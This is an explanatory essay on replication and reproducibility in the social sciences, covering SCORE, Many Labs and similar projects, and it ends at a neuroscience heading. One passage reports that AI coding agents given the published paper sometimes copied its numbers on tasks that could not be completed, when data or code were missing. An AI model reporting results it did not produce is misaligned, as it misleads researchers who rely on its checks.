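The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Each team usually took one key finding from a paper, followed the original method as closely as it could, and asked the original authors to comment on the design. According to *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), 97 percent of the original studies had significant results but only 36 percent of the replications did. The replications' effects were, on average, half as large as the originals'.

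A replication can fail because the original effect was real but smaller than published, so these failures don't show that two-thirds of the original findings were false. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, report that the replications had about 90 percent power to detect effects as large as the published ones. If every effect had been real but half as large as published, they would have had only about 37 percent power, almost exactly the success rate the group found.

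The economist Colin Camerer led two replication projects. In 2016 his team repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals, and 11 replicated. In 2018 it repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015, and 13 replicated. To allow for inflated effect sizes in the original papers, the 2018 team first recruited enough people for 90 percent power to detect an effect three-quarters of the published size, and recruited more if the result did not replicate.

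*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello et al., 2018) retested 28 psychological findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, giving each test to about half of its 125 samples. Fifteen of the findings replicated. Each test had thousands of participants, so low power is not a plausible explanation for the 13 that did not.

Preclinical cancer research, which uses cells and animals, did no better. According to Alongi and colleagues' summary of the 2021 project, 40 percent of 97 positive effects replicated, and the median replication effect was 85 percent smaller than the original. Null results replicated more often, in 80 percent of 15 cases.

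| Project | Findings retested | Share that replicated | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 100 psychology studies | 36% | About half the original |
| Camerer, 2016 | 18 economics experiments | 61% | About two-thirds |
| Camerer, 2018 | 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* | 62% | About half |
| Many Labs 2, 2018 | 28 psychology findings | 54% | Median fell from 0.60 to 0.15 standard deviations |
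| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 positive effects | 40% | Median 85% smaller |
| SCORE, 2026 | 274 claims in six fields | 55% | Median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10 |

Except for cancer biology, each rate is the share of replications that found a significant result in the same direction as the original. The cancer biology project combined five criteria. None of the rates applies to science as a whole, because the projects covered different journals and years and had different budgets.

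### How SCORE chose its claims

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started SCORE in 2019 to find out whether people and machines could score the credibility of about 3,000 papers. The researchers needed replications to check the scores, and they wanted a sample that represented the social and behavioural sciences. They began with 3,900 papers published in 62 journals from 2009 to 2018, chosen at random within each journal and year. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication, picking out one claim in each of 1,300 papers and several in each of the other 200.

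A claim had to be a positive result, backed by a statistical test on data about people or human organizations. Replicators had to test the claim in good faith. Following instructions that cited Nosek and Errington, they could keep the original method or change it to improve the test. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. A replicator today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on what the original claim was about. Independent reviewers checked each plan, along with an original author if one agreed, and the teams preregistered the plans before starting.

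The sample stopped being random when the researchers had to find teams willing and able to do the replications. Teams started replications of 198 papers and finished 164, about 11 percent of those eligible. Psychology's share of the sample rose from 25 to 35 percent, while the shares of education and political science fell. Expensive studies were probably the hardest to match with a team, and nobody knows whether they replicate better or worse than cheap ones.

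Teams collected new data to replicate about 60 percent of the finished papers. For the others, they used existing data that the original researchers hadn't, such as a later wave of a survey.

### What SCORE found

The replications produced a significant result with the original pattern for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1 percent. Many papers supplied more than one claim, and claims from the same paper may tend to fail together. Tyner and colleagues therefore also counted each paper once, so three claims from one paper each had a weight of one-third. On this measure, 80.8 of 164 papers replicated, or 49.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 43.8 to 54.7). Of the claims that didn't replicate, 98 showed no significant effect and 24 showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

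Tyner and colleagues converted most results to correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6 percent to about 1 percent.

The median replication had 99.6 percent power to detect an effect of the size originally reported, but like the 2015 project's 90 percent, that figure overstates the chance of detecting a smaller effect. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with the median sample of 545 people will detect it only about 65 percent of the time. Some of the 98 replications with null results therefore probably missed real effects that are much smaller than the published ones.

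Claims retested on existing data replicated about as often as claims retested on new data (51 versus 48 percent of papers), but their effects shrank much less. The median correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data and from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data. The replication effects were nearly equal, so the difference in shrinkage reflects the larger original effects reported for claims retested on new data.

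### Thirteen ways to count a success

Tyner and colleagues also applied 13 criteria for successful replication, which gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, with a median of 49.3 percent. The rates vary partly because some criteria could be applied only to some studies, but mostly because the criteria define replication differently.

The most common criterion for a successful replication is a significant result in the same direction as the original. A second criterion, which gave the lowest success rate, requires the original estimate to lie inside the replication's 95 percent confidence interval. A third, which gave the highest, requires a significant pooled estimate from a small meta-analysis of the original and the replication.

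The walking study shows how the criteria can lead to different conclusions. The original found an advantage of 2 marks with 120 students. Suppose one replication tests 240 students and finds an advantage of 0.9 marks, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.2. Another tests 2,000 students and finds an advantage of 1.0 marks, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4.

| Criterion | 240 students, 0.9 marks | 2,000 students, 1.0 marks |
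|---|---|---|
| Significant in the original direction | Fails | Succeeds |
| Original estimate inside the replication's interval | Succeeds | Fails |
| Pooled estimate significant | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The larger replication gives much better evidence both that walking helps and that the original study exaggerated how much. A single verdict of success or failure would leave out one of these findings.

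Pooling the original and replication results is a lenient test because every original study in the sample had a positive result, which pushes the pooled estimate in that direction. Held, Pawel and Micheloud (2024), in *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values*, applied this criterion to earlier projects and found a study that passed even though its replication showed an effect in the opposite direction.

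Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, argues that taking the median of such different measures makes no sense. He thinks a replication should address the question the original researchers asked. If they claimed an effect because they had rejected the null hypothesis at a threshold fixed in advance, the replicators should check whether the same rule lets them make the same claim. If the claim also included the size of the effect, the replicators should compare the sizes. Lakens regards the other eleven criteria as legitimate statistics for answering other questions.

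Deriving the criterion from the claim fits the view that claims are what should replicate. But the National Academies' objection to judging by significance alone still applies. The replication with 240 students fails by Lakens's first rule, even though its result is compatible with the original and it had little chance of detecting an advantage of one mark.

### Why two studies often can't settle it

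van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, checked how reliable the criteria are under SCORE's own conditions. They worked out what each criterion would conclude for pairs of studies whose true effects they had set themselves, with correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and sample sizes typical of SCORE. In every pair the original study was significant, as nearly all of SCORE's were.

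The significance criterion worked well for correlations of 0.3 or more. For a correlation of 0.1, it worked well only when the replication had about 2,200 participants, four times SCORE's median. The criterion that uses the replication's confidence interval performed badly because replications are usually larger than originals, which makes their intervals narrow. An imprecise original estimate will often fall outside a narrow interval even when both studies measure the same effect. When there was no effect, the ordinary pooled estimate was still significant up to 73 percent of the time, rather than the intended 5 percent.

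van Aert and colleagues concluded that one original and one replication often don't contain enough information to say whether a finding replicated. They therefore estimated the effects instead. For the 225 pairs that could be expressed as correlations, they used methods that allow for the fact that the original had been selected for being significant. The average correlation was 0.30 in the originals, 0.15 in the replications and 0.19 in the combined estimate from the method that performed best. That method found a significant effect in 73 percent of the pairs, although only 59 percent of the replications were significant by themselves.

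Another of their methods compares four possibilities: no effect and a small, medium or large effect. Of the 211 pairs the method could be applied to, about 21 percent clearly favoured no effect, 56 percent clearly favoured one of the three effect sizes, and 23 percent were inconclusive. In psychology, 37 percent were inconclusive.

So most of SCORE's claims are probably about real effects. But if Meehl was right that almost everything in psychology is slightly related to everything else, a non-zero correlation is weak support for a theory. The methods also assume that the original and the replication measured the same true effect, so they can't show whether some difference between the studies changed the effect.

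### How much low power explains

Even a correct finding may be unlikely to reach significance again if the study was small. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated the chance that a result with a given p-value would be significant again, in the same direction, in a new study of the same size. Their estimates cover the fields in the 2015, 2016 and 2018 projects. For a result with p = 0.05, the chance was between 10 and 25 percent. The chances were highest in experimental economics, but even there a result with p = 0.01 had only a 40 percent chance. An 80 percent chance required a p-value below 0.00006, and about one in six economics findings had one.

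Replications tend to find smaller effects than the original studies because of the winner's curse. Suppose walking raises students' test scores by one mark on average, and many teams test this with 120 students each. The measured benefit must be at least about 1.8 marks to be significant, so every team that finds a significant benefit overestimates it. A team that repeats one of these significant studies with the same design will on average find a benefit of one mark, and will usually not find a significant benefit.

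Most failed replications don't show that the original finding was a false positive. Vu and Faridani estimate that when a finding in experimental economics has p = 0.05, there is a 16 percent chance that the true effect is close to zero. A failed replication of the same size raises this chance only to 21 percent, while a successful one lowers it to 2 percent.

They blame low power rather than publication bias, but their conclusion is about findings with a particular p-value. If journals decide what to publish by looking at p-values, they treat two findings with the same p-value alike, so how selective they are doesn't affect those findings' chances of replicating. Publication bias still lowers the replication rate of the literature as a whole, because it fills journals with findings just under the significance threshold. The model also assumes that estimates scatter evenly around the true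 effect before publication, which is false if researchers try several analyses and report the best one.

Low power also competes less directly with weak theory as an explanation for failed replications than it seems to. A study has low power when its sample is too small to detect the true effect reliably. If a theory implied how large an effect should be, researchers could work out how many people to recruit, and if it led them to larger effects, small samples would be less of a problem.

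### Do fields with formal theory do better?

In SCORE, economics papers replicated slightly less often than psychology papers (42.5 percent of 24 papers, against 49.0 percent of 58). Economists write many of their theories as equations, and most psychologists don't, so economics should have done noticeably better if weak theory were the main cause of failed replications.

| Field | Papers replicated | Median correlation, original and replication | Median original sample |
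|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 47.2% of 36 | 0.24 and 0.10 | 156 |
| Economics | 42.5% of 24 | 0.28 and 0.13 | 194 |
| Education | 63.1% of 13 | 0.15 and 0.11 | 9,189 |
| Political science | 52.0% of 15 | 0.16 and 0.05 | 5,750 |
| Psychology | 49.0% of 58 | 0.29 and 0.11 | 107 |
| Sociology | 51.1% of 18 | 0.10 and 0.03 | 813 |

The sample sizes come from van Aert and colleagues, who counted claims, and the other figures from Tyner and colleagues, who counted papers.

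The comparison between economics and psychology is very uncertain because it rests on so few papers. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a 30-point lead for psychology to a 17-point lead for economics. Economics comes out ahead if one counts claims instead of papers. Among the pairs that van Aert and colleagues analysed, 63 percent of economics claims and 53 percent of psychology claims replicated. Camerer's 2016 economics project, which included only 18 experiments, also had a higher success rate than the previous year's psychology project.

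The comparison is also a poor test of the theory diagnosis, because a paper in an economics journal needn't test a prediction that a formal theory strictly implies. Many economists estimate the effects of a policy or look for patterns in survey data, and this work can be as discovery-oriented as the kitchen roll experiment. A fair test would sort claims by how strictly a theory implies them and compare their replication rates. Tyner and colleagues did not look for features of the claims that predicted replication, but they published the data so that others can.

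Education had by far the largest samples and the highest replication rate, but it contributed only 13 papers. Sociology had larger samples than economics or psychology, but its replication rate was not much higher. Vu and Faridani found a clearer pattern within economics, where a result with p = 0.05 had a 34 percent chance of replicating if it came from a randomized trial and a 43 to 50 percent chance if it came from a study that used natural comparisons in observational data. They attribute most of the difference to sample size.

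Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 replication projects and found no robust link between replication rates and field, and no improvement over time. This is evidence against any simple ranking that puts fields with formal theory first. But the projects measured success differently, and Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax suspect that some chose to report the more extreme results, which would blur real differences between fields.

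### Could hidden context explain the failures?

Many defenders of original findings say that the replicators changed something that mattered. Replicators could do this even when their methods are careful. Buzbas and Devezer cite a study in which five laboratories received identical cells, reagents and instructions, but their estimates of how the cells respond to a drug differed by up to 200-fold. According to the blog Replication Index, Harmon-Jones and colleagues argued in 2025 that many failed replications in research on motivation and emotion come from "messy methods" and not from false positives or invalid theories.

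If context explained most of the failures, though, it should make original studies fail too. Suppose an effect appears in only half of the settings where it might be studied, and nobody knows which. Then at most about half of the original studies should find it. For 200 of the SCORE papers, the team recorded every reported result, significant or not, and 2,747 of 3,066 (89.6 percent) were significant. Replications succeed about half the time, with larger samples.

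Supporters of the hidden-context explanation have two replies. Original researchers may leave their failures unpublished, or they may adjust a procedure in pilot studies until it works. The first reply appeals to publication bias, which concedes much of the case for the methods diagnosis. The second is plausible, since researchers do learn how to run their own experiments. But if they adjusted the procedure in ways they didn't report or understand, the published claim is broader than the evidence for it.

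Many Labs 2 tested more directly whether effects depend on context, by running the same procedure for each finding at dozens of sites. An effect that depends on context should be strong at some sites and absent at others. Effects varied significantly between sites for 11 of the 28 findings, but these were mostly the findings with the largest average effects. Only one of the findings that averaged close to zero varied significantly. In general, effect sizes depended more on which effect the researchers were studying than on where they studied it.

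This counts strongly against explanations that appeal to differences between student populations or countries, but it can't rule out a factor that all the sites shared. For example, the camera in the facial feedback replication was present in all 17 laboratories, so comparing them could not have revealed its effect.

Many Labs 4 and 5 tested whether expert advice would help studies replicate. According to Buzbas and Devezer, 17 laboratories in Many Labs 4 repeated a 1994 experiment in which students who wrote about their own death then rated the author of a pro-American essay more favourably than the author of an anti-American one. Some laboratories designed the study from the published description, and others followed guidance from the original authors. Only one laboratory replicated the result, and only seven found an effect in the original direction. Because the effect hardly appeared,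 the project couldn't show whether the guidance made a difference.

Many Labs 5 (Ebersole et al., 2020) retested ten studies from the 2015 project whose original authors had objected to the replication plans beforehand. Only one of the ten had replicated in that project. The team revised the plans, put them through expert peer review, and ran both the old and the revised versions in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per finding. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the revised ones.

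Expert revision therefore made almost no difference. Either the effects are far smaller than published, or the experts don't know which conditions produce them. The second would be a failure of theory, but it wouldn't rescue the original claims, since nobody could say when they hold.

One result from SCORE suggests that something besides chance and selective reporting affects replication outcomes. If none of the 274 claims were true, about 7 replications should still reach significance in the opposite direction by chance, but 24 did. Some of these may come from several claims in one paper failing together, or from biases in existing datasets. But some effects may really reverse under different conditions, and a theory of when they do so would be useful.

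### Can rigorous methods fix it?

In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported what looked like strong support for the methods diagnosis. Four laboratories looked for new effects in the social and behavioural sciences, confirmed 16 of them with large preregistered samples, and then replicated one another's findings. They reported that 86 percent of the replications succeeded, and that effects were on average 97 percent as large when a different laboratory repeated the study. The paper's title called high replicability "achievable".

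*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024. The journal's reasons included a lack of transparency about what the project was designed to test. The authors also had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the headline claim, although the paper said they had, and they had chosen some of them after seeing the data.

The retraction removes the best direct evidence that rigorous methods are enough, but it doesn't show that the individual effects were false or that the methods don't work. The study's design also couldn't separate the contribution of each practice, because no comparison group of laboratories worked without them. The laboratories confirmed each effect in a large sample before passing it on for replication, which would raise the success rate of any field, however good or bad its theories were.

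### Is half a low rate?

Tyner and colleagues say nobody knows the optimal replication rate. It should probably be lower for early exploration, where researchers test unlikely ideas, than for findings that governments or doctors are about to use. They conclude that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". Scientists and the public rely on published claims more than the evidence warrants.

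To gauge how overconfident people are, Rubin looks at six studies in which researchers forecast the results of replication projects. On average they expected about 63 percent of findings to replicate, and about 50 percent did. Rubin doubts that this gap of 13 percentage points amounts to a crisis. If the problem is overconfidence, he adds, one remedy is to teach scientists, journalists and the public that a replication rate of about half is realistic. Noah Haber, one of Tyner's co-authors, has likewise said that he is still "truly not sure" how much the rates should bother us.

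However, the forecasters had volunteered to predict replications, so they had probably heard about earlier failures, and other readers may expect much more than 63 percent to replicate. Also, a reader who knows that half of all findings replicate still doesn't know whether to believe a particular one.

Effect sizes also provide a benchmark that success rates lack. If published estimates were unbiased, replications would find larger effects about as often as smaller ones. In SCORE, replications found smaller effects for 80 percent of the papers. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project selected only positive results. But nearly nine in ten published results were positive anyway, so most of the selection must have happened before SCORE began.

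### Forecasting which findings will replicate

If forecasters could predict which findings would replicate, researchers could decide which to rely on and which to retest without replicating everything. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a replication succeeds, so the price is an estimate of the probability of success. Gordon and colleagues pooled the forecasts from four projects and found that the markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73 percent of 103 replications, so scientists evidently have some ability to tell which of their colleagues' results will replicate.

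SCORE was meant to use such forecasts on a much larger scale. *Replication Markets* (2020), written by the organizers of one forecasting team, explains the main difficulty. The organizers expected replicators to test only about 250 of the 3,000 claims, so they needed a way to reward forecasts even though most would never be checked against a replication result.

The forecasters may have relied largely on p-values. Vu and Faridani used their model to predict the results of the 2015, 2016 and 2018 projects from the original p-values alone, and their predictions had a smaller average error than the prediction markets' did. This suggests that traders got most of their information from the statistical strength of the findings, and that their judgements about theory added little. Theory could still matter, because a good theory may have led researchers to an effect large enough to produce a small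 p-value.

Automated methods have had mixed success at predicting which claims will replicate. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition in which these methods had to estimate each claim's chance of replicating, from 0 to 1. The organizers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster with no information who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

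*Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner, 2026) reports the results of all three rounds. In the first, none of the 10 teams beat 0.25 on 132 claims. In the second, all 15 teams beat it on 130 claims, and 78 percent of the claims the models rated in their top fifth replicated, against 33 percent of those in the bottom fifth. In the third, which used 41 claims about health behaviour, only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. Claims the models rated higher still replicated more often, at 61 percent for the top fifth and 29 percent for the bottom fifth, but the scores were less accurate as probabilities, and the claims with the highest scores replicated far less often than their scores implied.

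These figures somewhat overstate how well the models would work in practice, because Tyner represents each team by the model that turned out best in that round, and a journal would have to choose a model before knowing the results. The drop between the second and third rounds suggests that a model that does well on one set of claims can't yet be trusted to do well on the next.

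## What rerunning and reanalysing the same data has found

A replication needs new participants, more money and often a year of work, so most published claims will never be replicated. Checking a claim against its original data is much cheaper, and one person can often do it in a few days.

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth is sharply lower in countries whose public debt exceeds 90 percent of GDP, and advocates of austerity relied heavily on the paper. A graduate student and two co-authors later reanalysed the data and found a spreadsheet error, available observations that the original analysis had left out, and an unusual way of weighting countries. Correcting these problems substantially weakened the result (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*).

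The spreadsheet error is a failure of reproducibility, because the analysis described didn't produce the reported numbers. The weighting is a question of robustness, since somebody could defend it. Neither check could show whether high debt slows growth or slow growth raises debt. Reproducibility also doesn't rule out fraud, since a researcher who invents a dataset and analyses it correctly will have a reproducible paper.

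### How often the published numbers come back

SCORE, the programme that retested 274 claims on new data, also checked published analyses on the original data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers from the same 62 journals and years. They found posted data or received data on request for only 144 papers (24 percent). For another 38, they obtained the source data, such as a public survey, and tried to rebuild the dataset.

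The team tested 143 of these 182 papers. It called a claim precisely reproducible if every statistic matched the published one, and approximately reproducible if the statistics were within 15 percent and the p-value within 0.05. Of the papers tested, 53.6 percent reproduced precisely and 73.5 percent at least approximately.

If papers without data count as failures, the second figure drops to about 17.5 percent of the original 600. The lower figure better measures how often an outsider can verify a paper. The higher one is probably closer to how often papers report their results accurately, although authors who share data may be more careful than those who don't.

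Economics and political science had the highest reproduction rates. Miske and colleagues report precise reproduction for about two-thirds of the papers in each of these fields and 38 percent in the other four fields combined. These figures are from the accepted manuscript, whose counts differ slightly from those in the published paper. The most likely reason for the gap is journal policy. In 2018, 78 percent of the economics and political science journals in the sample required authors to share data or code, or checked the results themselves, compared with 7 percent of the other journals.

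But economics papers did no better than psychology papers when SCORE retested claims on new data. We would expect this if sharing rules make reports more accurate without making their claims more likely to be true, but the evidence is weak because the samples are small and mostly contain different papers.

### Where the results get lost

How much of the original work the checkers had to redo made a large difference in SCORE.

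| What the checkers had | Papers (rounded) | Precise | At least approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Source data only | 40 | 11% | 38% |

Checkers did worst when they had to rebuild the dataset themselves. To turn raw data into the dataset used in the statistical tests, researchers remove participants, merge files, fill in or drop missing answers, and combine questionnaire items into scores. Papers often describe these steps in a sentence or two, and authors who share the script for their tests don't always share the one that prepared the data.

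Suppose the walking team tested 131 students and dropped 11 who "did not follow the instructions". Anyone who has the final file of 120 students will get averages of 26 and 24. A colleague who starts from the raw file has to guess whom to drop. If this colleague keeps four walkers who stopped after eight minutes and averaged 20 marks, the walkers' average falls to 25.6 and their advantage shrinks from 2 marks to 1.6, so the claim does not count as reproduced under SCORE's 15 percent rule.

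The failure comes from an undescribed choice, not from an arithmetic mistake by the team or the colleague, so it is partly a robustness problem. Miske and colleagues note that a check can fail because the checker made an error, had slightly different data or gave up too soon. When several teams had tried the same claim, Miske and colleagues counted the attempt that came closest. Papers whose authors share code may also have had cleaner analyses to begin with, so missing code doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop in the table.

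Starting from the raw data is still worthwhile, because serious errors can go unnoticed in the final dataset. Kubota and colleagues describe two statisticians who reconstructed the analyses behind gene-expression tests meant to guide cancer treatment and found misaligned samples and wrong labels. These errors invalidated key conclusions and in some cases put patients at risk.

### Several analysts, one dataset

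SCORE measured robustness by letting other people choose the analysis. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) report that 457 analysts reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies, with at least five analysts per claim. Each analyst received the original paper and data, chose the analysis they thought best, and had to reach a single conclusion about the claim.

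Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect. For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalysis reached the original conclusion. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74 percent chance of agreeing, we would expect all five to agree for only about 22 claims. The disagreement is therefore concentrated in some claims, while others hold up under nearly any reasonable analysis.

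The analysts agreed much less about the size of the effects. Aczel and colleagues counted two results as the same if they were within 0.05 standard deviations of each other. In the walking study that is a quarter of a mark, so an analyst who found an advantage of 1.7 marks instead of 2 would count as disagreeing. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses came that close, and 57 percent did when the tolerance was four times as wide. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, with a median of 0.35 standard deviations against 0.43 in the original papers. The team says the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both.

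Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the spread. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert agreed with the original study no more often than others, and reviewers found no sign that poor statistics were responsible. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, where analysts have more variables to choose among.

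The sample makes the literature look better than it is in one respect, because the team could include only studies with available data and removed those that had failed a reproducibility check. The analysts could also see the original analysis, which may have led them to analyse the data in a similar way. On the other hand, they chose which studies to work on, and some may have wanted to find something new.

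*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, published in *Nature* the same month, is more reassuring. More than 85 percent of the claims it covers were computationally reproducible, and 72 percent of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction in robustness checks. The median reanalysed effect was 99 percent of the published one. These results may differ from SCORE's partly because a robustness check often keeps most of the original analysis and changes one piece of it, whereas SCORE's analysts could start afresh.

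In the best-known study of this kind, published by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in 2020, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one brain-imaging dataset. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their answers varied considerably. Yet some teams that disagreed about a hypothesis had produced very similar maps of brain activity, and when the organizers pooled the teams' maps, they found a consensus about which regions were active. Much of the disagreement must therefore have arisen when each team turned its map into a yes or a no. A hypothesis that names a brain region seldom specifies exactly where the region ends or how much activity counts as a yes.

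### Claims that don't pick out an analysis

The analysts often answer different questions because the claim they received is compatible with several, so their differing results do not necessarily show that statistics is arbitrary.

Aczel and colleagues cite a project in which 46 teams analysed the same recordings of speech to answer one research question. Its organizers concluded that researchers might find evidence for or against a prediction depending on how they turned the speech signal into something measurable.

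Suppose a theory holds that people emphasize a surprising word, such as "blue" in "blue banana". One analyst measures the word's pitch, a second its loudness and a third its length. In the recordings, "blue" lasts 30 milliseconds longer before "banana" than before "sky", but it is no higher or louder. All three analysts do their statistics correctly, but the third reports that the data support the theory and the other two report that they don't.

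Data from ten times as many speakers would make the three analysts more confident in their results without settling their disagreement. They need to know how the theory defines emphasis. If speakers are trying to help the listener, the relevant measure is whatever listeners notice, which researchers can find out separately. If speakers merely hesitate while they plan an unusual phrase, length is the relevant measure and the other two results don't count against the theory. The choice of measure is one of the unwritten premises that Meehl complained about, and the analysts' disagreement has exposed it.

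Aczel and colleagues consider vague claims a plausible cause of the variation they found, but they couldn't test this. Their design probably allowed vagueness to contribute, because they required each claim to be phrased in conceptual rather than statistical terms, and the analysts had to translate it into a statistical test. They also excluded studies whose claims were too ambiguous to link to a single test, so their sample omits the vaguest part of the literature.

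They suggest running the competing analyses on replications too, to find out whether a disagreement matters. If length supports the theory in every new set of recordings and pitch never does, the choice of measure reflects something about how people speak. If the measure that supports the theory varies at random, the original disagreement was probably noise. A check on one dataset can't distinguish these cases.

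Vague claims are only part of the reason analysts' results differ. Analysts who agree completely on what a claim means can still treat missing answers or outliers differently, and some make mistakes.

### AI agents as checkers

Checking papers by hand takes a lot of work. One reproduction of 110 economics and political science papers involved 347 social scientists. Researchers have therefore tried using AI agents, language models that can open files, write and run code, and correct their own errors without a person directing each step.

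*REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 112 social science papers that human experts had already checked. For each paper, an agent received the PDF, the data and code, and a list of the main findings, and had to return a score from 1 to 4. A score of 1 meant the main findings could not be reproduced, 2 meant there were minor problems in the code, 3 meant there were minor problems in the reporting, such as rounding errors, and 4 meant the findings reproduced fully.

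The best of three existing agents gave the right score for 21.4 percent of the papers, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues then built an agent with better instructions, which reached 36.6 percent. A program that always answered 4 would have done better, at 43 percent, because the correct score was 4 for 48 of the 112 papers.

Many of the agents' failures were simple mistakes, such as declaring data missing when the files were in another folder or overlooking error messages in the log from the statistics program Stata. Agents had both inspected the code and compared the results in only 42 percent of the cases where they gave a 4 to a paper that deserved a 1.

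All of these agents ran on a model from May 2024, and newer ones are far better at the mechanical part. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested two commercial coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Each task was to run a paper's materials and report a particular result, such as a coefficient. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right and completed every task for 78 percent of the papers. The figures for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1 and 35.8 percent. Claude Code repaired every missing package and broken file path it encountered, while Codex often gave up. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

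They don't show that agents can now do what Hu and colleagues asked. Alizadeh and colleagues chose results that came out identically in three manual runs, because they wanted to measure the agents rather than the papers. An agent could therefore do well without noticing a single coding error. Kubota and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI-led teams were substantially worse than human teams at finding coding and data errors. Later models may have closed that gap, but a test that uses only working code can't show whether they have.

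The benchmark included 10 tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents recognized all of them when they had only the files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90 percent, because the agents sometimes copied the number from the paper. When Alizadeh and colleagues also told them to try defensible alternatives and choose the result closest to the published one, Claude Code's accuracy was 70 percent and Codex's was 60 percent. Ten tasks in three runs are only 30 attempts, so the exact numbers mean little. For Claude Code, at least, access to the paper seems to have caused the drop, since the extra instruction did not lower its accuracy further.

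This is a problem for any checker that adjusts its analysis to match the published number. Kubota and colleagues built a system that reads a paper's description of its methods, writes code to match, runs it on the data, and compares the output with the published table. A language model rates the match from 0 to 100, and if the rating is below 95, the system revises the code and tries again. Its failures can reveal steps that the paper left out. Success after many attempts shows that some analysis of the data gives the published numbers, but not necessarily the analysis described in the paper.

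Agents are much less accurate when they have to write their own code from the paper. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), the strongest models exactly matched a little over 40 percent of the coefficients and standard errors they produced. Descriptive statistics were easier to reproduce than the main results, and whole tables or papers were harder still.

AI agents can also serve as the independent analysts in a robustness study. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis often reached opposite conclusions, on all three datasets tested. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a finding by Bertran and colleagues that the spread of results among AI analysts is comparable to that among human teams, and that changing the model or its assigned persona shifts the results even among methodologically sound runs.

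These results qualify the argument about vague claims, because the AI analysts had also been told the estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, and they still disagreed. Naming the quantity removes the speech analysts' problem, but an analyst estimating a policy's effect must still decide which other variables to adjust for. That decision, too, depends on a theory of what causes what.

Agreement between AI agents can also mislead, because they may share the same analytic habits. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares the statistical models that Claude Code and Codex chose with those of human teams working on the same social science question. It lists 32 analytic decisions that some human teams made but neither agent ever did. Codex used ordinary linear regression alone in 84 percent of its models and Claude Code in 60 percent, compared with 4 percent for the humans.

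Better agents will make it practical to run these checks on every paper before publication, which would catch many errors but would not test the claims on new data. An agent could try many defensible models on the responses to three nouns and three verbs, but somebody would still have to scan people reading other words to find out whether the result generalises.

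## Computational neuroscience: rerunning a model and rebuilding it

Computational neuroscientists often collect no new observations. They write equations for nerve cells and the connections between them, solve the equations on a computer, and compare the simulated activity with recordings from real brains. One widely used model of a neuron, by Eugene Izhikevich, has two equations:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

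du/dt = a(0.2v − u)

Here v is the voltage across the cell's membrane, I is the input, and u is a recovery variable that lowers the voltage again at a speed set by a. When v crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike, and the program resets v. A network model links many such neurons through synapses, each with a strength and a delay.

Researchers who simulate a network of 1,000 neurons are claiming that a kind of mechanism produces a kind of behaviour, not that a brain contains that exact network. They might claim, for example, that synapses which change with the timing of spikes will organize a network into regular firing patterns. If the claim is right, the behaviour should persist when anything outside the mechanism changes, such as the programming language or the random numbers.

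### Two checks that fail for different reasons

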